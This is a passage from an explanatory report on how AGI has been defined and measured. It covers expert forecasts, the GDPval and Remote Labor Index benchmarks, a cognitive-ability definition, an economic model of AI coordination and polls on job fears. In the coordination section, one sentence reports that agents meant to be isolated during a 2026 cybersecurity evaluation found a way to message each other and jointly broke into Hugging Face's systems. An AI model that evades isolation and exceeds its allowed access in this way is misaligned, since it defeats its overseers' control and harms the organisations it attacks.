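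The 2050 date also assumes that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent, and 2050 was their median year if it happens. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so these estimates imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50 percent later. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave the same 80 percent chance and a median year of 2047.

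Asking when panelists will agree avoids the need for an official judge, but it measures opinion as well as technology. The Forecasting Research Institute had already had trouble with this kind of question. A comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes how the institute corrected a report that had presented a predicted share of votes as a probability. The average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid." If everyone were certain of that share, the probability of a majority choosing "rapid" would be zero, not 23 percent.

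In the same 2026 round, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of having at least as much impact as agriculture by 2040. Their other answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of agreement by 2039 that AGI exists. The two questions are not strictly comparable, but the difference fits Karnofsky's view that AI could transform the world before it could do nearly every office job.

### How the forecasts fared

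Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done pretty well by taking the leaders' predictions for six months ahead and expecting them to come true in six to 18 months.

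Todd's own forecasts, made for LEAP in August 2025, were also too low, although he expected faster progress than most of the panel. He predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. By the end of 2025 they had already reached 40 percent on FrontierMath and 53 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, and by September 2026 they had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath.

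Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd also writes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

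Forecasts made in 2026 also became outdated quickly. LEAP asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster says a mid-January prediction about software tasks already looked too cautious by early March.

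"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. But many of those forecasters were junior AI professionals who already expected HLMI by 2040, sooner than the researchers in Grace and colleagues' surveys did.

These errors suggest that the dates of 2047 and 2050 are more likely to be too late than too early, though test scores measure much less than the ability to do every task or occupation. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by this point, but revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters were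 least accurate about AI's capabilities, which are the basis of nearly all these survey definitions, and most accurate about whether AI would visibly change the number of people in work.

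## Tests that turn a definition into a score

Two tests published in the fall of 2025 come close to Nilsson's employment test. Each measures how often AI systems' results on samples of paid work are at least as good as a professional's. OpenAI, whose Charter had defined AGI by economically valuable work seven years earlier, published one, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the other with the company Scale AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on OpenAI's test and 2.5 percent on the other.

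### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) drew the tasks in *GDPval* from 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. An occupation qualified if a language model classified at least 60 percent of its tasks in the government's O*NET database as digital.

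Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product made by a professional. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm must use two field investigators' notes to write a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

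Other experts from the same occupation graded a subset of 220 tasks. They compared the professional's product with the AI's without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because the model Grok's output occasionally included its name. Two experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time.

A model's score is the share of comparisons its product won or tied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score in the first round, at 47.6 percent. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, at 74 percent, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Epoch AI's comparison of three such tests.

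How ties are counted greatly affects whether a model meets the Charter's definition on GDPval. The standard GPT-5.2 model's 71 percent consisted of 50 percent wins and 21 percent ties. If "outperform humans" means doing better than they do, the model outperformed professionals on half the tasks, which is not "most," but if matching them is enough, it passed comfortably.

GDPval also covers much less than the Charter's "economically valuable work." It leaves out physical labor and any task that requires talking to other people, using a company's own software or drawing on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each request contains all the context the worker needs, although in a real job people often have to work out what the task is. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

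### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* from individual projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The freelancers sold them samples of past work for an average of $41. The researchers started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that would be hard to test, such as local photography, which requires someone to be there, and improving a website's search ranking, which takes time to measure. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. Typical projects are animating a 3D model of a set of earbuds, arranging a song for particular instruments and drawing interior designs for an apartment. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, and half took 11.5 hours or less.

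Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94 percent of the time. In the first results, from October 2025, the best system was the AI agent Manus, at 2.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1 percent and GPT-5 1.7 percent, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*.

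Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the top score in July 2026 was 15.8 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. Some news accounts, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The 15.8 percent score matches 38 successes in 240 projects, so the evaluators probably finished the rest later.

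Better models account for only part of the increase. Brand and Burnham report that the first round gave AI agents one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticized the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. But Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so 15.8 percent is probably too low for the end of 2026.

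The automation rate counts every project equally, whatever the client paid. The median project cost $200, and the whole set was worth more than $140,000. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would score 50 percent but earn at most about 17 percent of the money. As with the Charter's "most," the result depends heavily on the unit counted. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report the dollars each agent would have earned.

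### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 probably did so much better on GDPval mainly because the two tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually delivered as text and office documents. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index must be able to judge a project by looking or listening, so the projects are mostly design, video, audio and 3D modeling, where AI is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. They think high scores on it show that AI could help workers a great deal, but not that it could complete whole projects.

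Project length seems to matter less. Brand and Burnham suggest length as one reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, but the Center for AI Safety later found that a model's success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

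Tidy instructions probably also raise scores on GDPval. A third test, APEX-Agents, gives models tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and a cluttered set of files, including duplicates and unrelated projects. These tasks take people only two hours on average, but in February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 30 percent of them. The comparison with GDPval is imperfect because the APEX-Agents tasks had been revised to make them harder for AI.

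Grading may also explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, because both tests rely on human experts for their main results and compare the AI's work with a professional's. Still, appearances can fool a hurried judge. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent, almost three times the human evaluators' score.

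If scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ mainly because the tests cover different kinds of work, a single score for "work" depends on the mix. Suppose 80 percent of an economy's computer work resembled GDPval and 20 percent resembled the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 would match or beat professionals on 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 57.3 percent of it. With a 60 to 40 split, the figure would be 43.6 percent, and the model would no longer do "most" of the work.

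Brand and Burnham expect higher scores on these tests to mean that AI is more useful, but they don't think even very high scores would show that it can replace whole professions. People would delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do. Epoch AI has tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. These results come from one small organization judging its own work, but its tasks, unlike GDPval's, require a model to find the context for itself.

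Worry about jobs influenced these tests more than it influenced any of the earlier definitions. Mazeika and colleagues begin by calling the automation of labor "a subject of profound societal interest and concern," and Patwardhan and colleagues begin with the debate over AI's effect on the labor market. But neither group offers its score as a definition of AGI. Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of the Remote Labor Index, published a definition of AGI the same month and left paid work out of it.

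### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 percent of the total score, so a system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities scores 100 percent and counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
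|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tests are easy for people. For example, one general-knowledge question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Both models scored zero on the tests of long-term memory, which check whether a system still remembers a story, or a user's correction, some time later.

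One strength of this approach, as Aguilera Briones points out, is that psychologists had settled the list of abilities before anyone applied it to AI. A company therefore cannot drop the abilities its model is bad at without admitting that it changed the list. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose the weights and adapt the tests for machines, and the psychological theory does not justify those choices. They also don't specify whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when a person prompts it.

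The total is an average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A system that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90 percent, although it could never learn a new job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the ten scores. The choice of method can change the result greatly, and GPT-5 would get zero if the scores were multiplied instead of added.

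*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still takes its figures for AI from the same table of 2025 scores. The 57 percent is surely out of date, but some of the most striking progress since then would not raise it. AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI," and that their score does not directly predict automation. Their standard is one educated person, while the Remote Labor Index compares AI with many different specialists. A lawyer who could score 100 percent on the cognitive test might fail nearly every freelance project because they have never used 3D modeling software. Both labor tests largely miss the biggest weakness found by the cognitive test, a lack of long-term memory. A system with that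 weakness could still do well on them because every task comes with the information needed to complete it.

### When machines change the work

All these labor tests use a fixed set of tasks, but the work people do changes once machines can do some of it. Togelius (2024) argues in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* that this makes the Charter's definition useless. Once a machine outperforms people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable and people find something else to do. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that few people would farm and many would be management consultants or software developers.

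Suppose people in an economy work 100 hours, 60 of them farming. Machines then take over 57 of those 60, and people use the freed time for new kinds of work.

| Kind of work | People's hours before | Hours machines take over | People's hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Other existing work | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| New work | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 100 |

The machines do 57 percent of the old mix of work, which is "most," but they can do none of the new mix, the 100 hours that people are now paid for. Counting the machines' own output barely raises their share, because that output has become cheap. If the harvest that once took 57 hours of labor now costs as much as 2 hours of pay, the machines' share of the new economy is 2 out of 102, or about 2 percent.

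Fixing a base year keeps a score from falling just because people have moved on to other work. Karnofsky and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in their definitions, and GDPval chose its occupations using data from 2024. The Remote Labor Index has a measure called "autoflation," the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the same bundle of projects. A fixed base also makes the score more useful to people who want to know how much machines will change daily life. A farmer in the old economy would have learned more about that from "57 percent" than from "2 percent."

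But a fixed base year has drawbacks. In the farming example, tractors and harvesters would pass the labor test, although nobody would call them generally intelligent. The choice of year can also work against AI. Togelius imagines taking a language model back to the distant past, where it would be of little use because it could not milk cows or harvest wheat. Tasks also become outdated. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 percent of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier with hindsight. Replacing old tasks with new ones could lower scores even if no machine had gotten worse. In the farming example, it would lower the machines' score from 57 percent to zero.

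Togelius goes further and calls it "preposterous" that any technology could be better than people at the work they invent in response to it. This does not follow from the history of farming, because tractors cannot learn to write software. A machine that could learn any new job as fast as a person does could also do the 57 hours of new work. The objection is strong against counting tasks in a single year, but much weaker against definitions that require a system to learn unfamiliar work, such as Goertzel's definition and Nilsson's "educable systems".

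### Competence and coordination

In October 2026, Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind proposed measuring AI by its effect on the economy. Shane Legg had earlier named AGI and helped define universal intelligence. In *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, the three argue that tests of a single AI agent miss most of what determines economic change. Companies do most of the economy's work, and a company's output depends on how good its members are and how well they work together. Imas and colleagues call these *competence* and *coordination*.

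The companion paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), works through an economy of 14 people. Six coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the reverse, and two coordinators have 1 at both but are very good at helping others work together. A team's competence, $L$, is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which a weak skill pulls down sharply:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

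A coder working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 at both skills, so their competence is 5. Neither has learned anything, but the team is almost three times as productive at the same scale.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully get. Output per worker in a firm of $m$ workers is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{\bar{y}_*} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

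where $\bar{y}_*$ is the members' average coordination. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is what workers gain by building on each other's output, and the last is the cost of spreading their attention over more colleagues. When coordination is below 1, output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − $\bar{y}_*$) − 1. A coordination of 0.75, typical of the coders and writers, gives a best size of 6 workers. At 0.9 it is 16.5, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, and a bigger firm always produces more per worker.

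Imas and colleagues thus distinguish four levels of AI. The last column shows what happens in their example, where AI firms and people can sell in two markets, one very large and one small.

| Level | Task skills | Coordination | Effect on the 14 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average person's, but not above the best person's at everything | At least the average person's, but below 1 | All keep their jobs, but the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
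| Supercompetent AI | Above everyone's | No higher than 1 | Coordinators (0.48) earn more than specialists (0.39) |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best person's at everything | Above 1 | One giant AI firm takes over the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above everyone's | Above 1 and above everyone's | Coordinators lose their jobs, but specialists still work in the small market |

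Imas describes the levels as based on how they transform the economy, but in the example's definitions only the coordination threshold of 1 is economic. It marks the point where growth stops making firms less efficient. The other conditions compare AI with individual people, as cognitive definitions do.

The Charter's phrase "outperform humans" also doesn't specify whether the humans work alone or together. In the model, minimal AGI matches the average person working alone, whose competence in the example is about 1.7, but is still far behind an ordinary team of coders and writers. Existing tests do little to measure this difference. GDPval leaves out communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require it.

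Imas and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents still coordinate badly. In one study, teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost context or did not check their work properly. But agents can evidently organize themselves to do things they were not assigned. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them jointly broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

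Employment can fall gradually or suddenly in this model. In two further examples, Imas and colleagues raised what people could get without taking these jobs from 0.25 to 1, which makes the jobs harder to keep. When AI's task skills improved from 3 to about 3.3, a firm that employed both people and AI gradually replaced its specialists. When AI's coordination improved instead, all 12 specialists kept their jobs until it reached about 0.85, then lost them at once because AI-only firms had become cheaper. This happened well below the threshold of 1 for supercooperative AI, so someone waiting for AI to reach that threshold would not have anticipated the job losses.

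Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. The model compares economies that have fully adjusted and does not include how long the transition between them takes. The more cautious conclusion is that AI may lower wages before it eliminates jobs.

### Narayanan's case against a sudden end to jobs

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doesn't expect employment to collapse suddenly, mainly because adoption takes time. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, he argued that no milestone a company might reach in the lab "will suddenly put us all out of work" (Narayanan, 2026). He accepts that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but expects it to go through the same stages of adoption as electricity.

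If Narayanan is right, a company could build a system that meets the labor definition of AGI without causing mass unemployment that year. His argument is consistent with the sudden job losses in Imas and colleagues' model, because "sudden" there means that a small improvement has a large effect, however long that effect takes to arrive.

The argument is strongest for work that depends on physical equipment, legal responsibility or personal trust, and weaker for work done entirely on a computer, because software spreads quickly. Narayanan acknowledges that software engineering and AI research are having to work out how to adapt sooner than most other fields. He also accepts that self-improving AI might break the historical pattern, though he does not expect even that to end jobs suddenly. The history of electricity can't fully support that expectation, because no earlier technology improved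 itself.

Narayanan wants tests to measure ability and also the other things that determine whether an organization can use an AI agent. He says the public tends to think rising test scores mean AI agents are about to take everyone's jobs. If he is right, the tests may be causing some of the worry about jobs.

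## Polls on job fears and the employment figures behind them

American workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology rose between 2021 and 2023 and again between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI published its labor-based definition of AGI in 2018, before either increase. Rising unemployment does not explain the second increase, since the US rate was slightly lower in November 2026 than in the summer of 2025.

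### When the worry rose

The best evidence comes from questions that pollsters repeat in the same words. Since 2017, Gallup has asked employed Americans whether they worry that their job will "become obsolete because of technology" in the near future. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent said yes in August 2026, up seven points in a year. Gallup (2023) provides the earlier results and the exact wording, which changed only slightly after the first year.

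Gallup also asks workers how likely it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate their job within five years. Pew Research Center asks all adults how they feel about AI in daily life and how they expect it to affect the number of jobs over the next 20 years. The table gives the results in percent.

| Year | Worried own job will become obsolete (Gallup) | Own job likely to go within five years (Gallup) | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) |
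|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13 | 13 | | |
| 2018 | 15 | | | |
| 2019 | 17 | 13 | | |
| 2021 | 15 | | 37 | |
| 2022 | | | 38 | |
| 2023 | 22 | 14–15 | 52 | |
| 2024 | | 15 | 51 | 64 |
| 2025 | 20 | 15 | 50 | |
| 2026 | 27 | 18 | 52 | 71 |

Small changes in the first column could be due to chance. Gallup asked 491 workers the question in 2023 and, according to Gallup (2026), 507 in its latest sample. With samples of that size, chance is an unlikely explanation only when two years differ by at least about six points. The seven-point rises from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025 to 2026 are just above that threshold. The changes between 2017 and 2021 and the dip in 2025 are below it.

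College graduates account for nearly all of the increase since 2021. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share of graduates who were worried rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2023, while the share of other workers stayed at about 24 percent. By August 2026 the figures were 29 percent for graduates and 25 percent for other workers, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the poll. In 2023 Gallup explained the rise by saying that people had begun to associate automation with writing and computer code as well as with warehouse robots. The people who write and read about AGI are mostly graduates, so if fear for their own jobs ever affected how they used the term, it is more likely to have done so after 2021 than before.

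On the five-year question, the rise came later. Gallup found that the share of workers who thought their job was likely to disappear was 13 percent in 2017 and only 15 percent in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. It reached 18 percent in February 2026, in a survey of 23,717 workers. Worry had increased within a year of ChatGPT's release, but the two sets of answers are compatible because someone can worry about an event without thinking it likely.

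In a Pew survey from December 12–18, 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). By early August 2023 the figure was 52 percent, and it has stayed within two points of that since. The increase therefore came in the eight months after most people first heard of ChatGPT. During those months, prominent researchers also warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and Pew's question does not distinguish between kinds of concern.

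The share of adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs kept rising after general concern about AI had leveled off. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. The share expecting fewer jobs was seven points higher than in August 2024, and among adults under 30 it had risen from 61 to 73 percent. General concern held steady at about 52 percent nationally, but among adults under 30 it rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while it fell among people aged 50 to 64.

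### One's own job and everyone else's

People are much more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. In February 2026, 18 percent of workers told Gallup that their job was likely to disappear within five years. A month later, in a Fox News poll cited by the news site LatestLY, 60 percent of registered voters said that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years. Makridis found in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most rounds of Gallup's workforce survey since 2023, only 3 to 4 percent of workers called losing their job "very likely."

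These answers need not conflict. If AI eliminated 15 of the 100 jobs in a small economy, all 100 workers could be right to predict fewer jobs, and 85 of them could also be right to predict that they would keep theirs. The answers also depend on the period a question covers. In 2017, Gallup found that 13 percent of workers thought they would probably lose their job to technology within five years, and 26 percent thought they would within 20 years. Pew's question about fewer jobs uses the 20-year period.

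In a poll of 4,531 adults in early June 2026, 53 percent feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The share varied little by age, sex or education.

Small changes in wording can double the apparent level of fear. Gallup found that 27 percent of workers worried about technology making them obsolete, while a survey from about the same time by the testing company ETS and the Harris Poll found that 58 percent feared becoming obsolete for lack of skills, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won’t Keep Up* (2026). Comparing the 2017 Gallup figure with the 2026 Harris figure could make fear seem to have more than quadrupled, but it roughly doubled in Gallup's own polls.

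American workers in 2026 were unusually worried about technology, but not about layoffs in general. In the August 2026 Gallup poll, 24 percent feared a layoff for any reason and 33 percent feared cuts to their benefits, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In August 2009, in the aftermath of the financial crisis, 31 percent had feared a layoff.

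### Fear of unemployment and fear of catastrophe

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, which ended on August 18, 2025, covered fears about both jobs and humanity's future. Seventy-one percent were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently," as quoted in New India Abroad's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs* reports that 58 percent thought AI could put the future of humankind at risk and 67 percent expected uncontrollable consequences.

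More people were worried about jobs (71 percent) than agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe (58 percent), but these figures add up to 129, so at least 29 percent of respondents must have held both views. The comparison is rough, because agreeing that something *could* happen is easier than being concerned about it. Still, it gives no support to the idea that fear for jobs had replaced fear of catastrophe. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports that unemployment ranked second among people's concerns, behind political chaos, which no well-known definition of AGI mentions.

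Other polls are harder to interpret because they don't include questions about people's reasons. In October 2026, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A person could hold that opinion because they worry about layoffs, the risk of extinction, or AI's effect on homework.

### Surveys outside the United States

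International polls were more optimistic. In 2018 the Wellcome Global Monitor, for which Gallup interviewed people in more than 140 countries, found that 58 percent expected science and technology to increase the number of jobs in their area, and 21 percent expected a decrease. Kaye's *‘Bring on the robots, but bring us with you’* cites these figures alongside a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of British workers did not expect technology to eliminate their job within five years. Neither question was specifically about AI, and neither provides a series to compare with the American one.

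King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) is the first report from a British survey designed to be repeated, which covers the attitudes of the public, young people, university students and employers. The polling company Opinium interviewed them in the second half of April 2026. The survey should show future changes in British opinion, but it started too late to show whether worry rose after ChatGPT as it did in the United States.

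### What had happened to work by late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.2 percent in July 2025, just before the Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 percent of respondents were concerned about permanent job losses. However, the labor market was not strong. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) describes stalled hiring as well as the small drop in payrolls. Stalled hiring harms people looking for their first job far more than people who already have one.

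Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers made 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, so the layoffs blamed on AI are roughly a quarter of 1 percent of the usual monthly total. The count depends on what companies choose to say. Some may blame AI for cuts that have more to do with weak sales, because investors like to hear about efficiency, and others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

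Goldman Sachs says AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data center construction has added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend. These jobs do not make up for the layoffs, since a graphic designer who loses a job is unlikely to become an electrician on a building site.

Workers rarely blame AI for losing a job. Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to give the main reason in their own words, and in early 2026 only 1 percent named AI or automation (James and Pendell, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*). Many mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, and James and Pendell point out that AI may have influenced those decisions without the workers knowing it. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a separate poll of 1,250 employed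 adults, in which about 3 percent had lost a job to AI, 6 percent had found work in a role that AI created, and 9 percent had received a promotion connected with AI. The 3 percent is probably too low, because a poll of employed people misses anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another.

The strongest evidence of harm concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses records from the payroll company ADP. It reports a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline among young workers remained after the researchers adjusted for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales.

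Something other than AI could have hurt the same young people's job prospects. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and firms that want to shrink often start by hiring fewer beginners. Adjusting for a firm's overall situation would not fully remove that effect. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) also found no discernible disruption to the labor market as a whole 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

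The Stanford and Yale findings can both be right. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2 percent of the workforce and their employment fell by 13 percent, total employment would fall by about a quarter of 1 percent. That drop would be hard to see in national figures, even though it would be very serious for recent graduates. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do far longer tasks, so neither is a good guide to the size of the effect now.

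The young may therefore have good reason for their growing pessimism, but the workers who fear losing their jobs are not always the ones who lose them. Makridis found that workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear for their jobs as those who use it a few times a month or year. James and Pendell found that 22 percent of people who had recently lost jobs were frequent users, compared with 28 percent of people in work. Both findings may arise because frequent users regularly see what AI can do, while their employers still value them for knowing how to use it. People in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks are also more fearful, and the gap between them and other workers began to widen in early 2026. Workers seem to be reacting at least partly to what AI can do, before many of them have lost jobs to it.

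### Early-career mathematicians

In mathematics, AI's advances in research also threaten researchers' jobs. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of the respondents answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so a later survey might have found more pessimism.

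The survey covers a small group, and people upset by the news may have been more likely to reply. It is still informative about the hypothesis, which treats open-ended research and paid work as rival ways to define AGI. When an AI system proves theorems, a bookkeeper can read the news without feeling threatened, but a postdoc sees a system that does the postdoc's job and would probably call it a step toward AGI under either definition. As AI gets better at research, more scientists and engineers will be in the postdoc's position, and polls about jobs will increasingly pick up fears about automated research.

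### What polls can't show about cause

No major poll appears to have asked people what they think AGI means. Pew asks about "artificial intelligence," and Gallup asks about technology or about automation, robots and AI together. The polls therefore don't connect worry about jobs with any definition of AGI, as the hypothesis requires. A person who expects mass unemployment may think of AGI as a conscious machine, or may never have heard the term.

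The dates are a problem for the strongest version of the hypothesis. In August 2017, eight months before OpenAI published its Charter, workers' fear of becoming obsolete was at its lowest point in Gallup's series. The series begins too late to measure the fears that followed Frey and Osborne's 2013 study, but the large increases that pollsters measured came years after the Charter.

Even the cause of the fear is uncertain. Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's social research in the United States, told Axios in 2023 that ChatGPT "seems like the obvious catalyst" for that year's rise (Axios' *New office lingo* (2023)). The timing makes this plausible, but Gallup had not asked workers why they were worried. They could have been reacting to their own use of ChatGPT, news stories about it or executives' warnings about jobs. Annual polls are also too infrequent to show whether people became worried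 before or after they first heard AGI described as a replacement for workers.

A randomized experiment could directly test part of the link between job fears and the definition of AGI. Pollsters could give half of a large sample a news story about layoffs due to AI and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone to say in their own words what AGI is. If the first group mentioned jobs much more often, that would show that worry about work can change what people mean by the term. To find out whether it has, pollsters would have needed to ask what AGI means every year since at least 2017.

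## News coverage, politics and the question of cause

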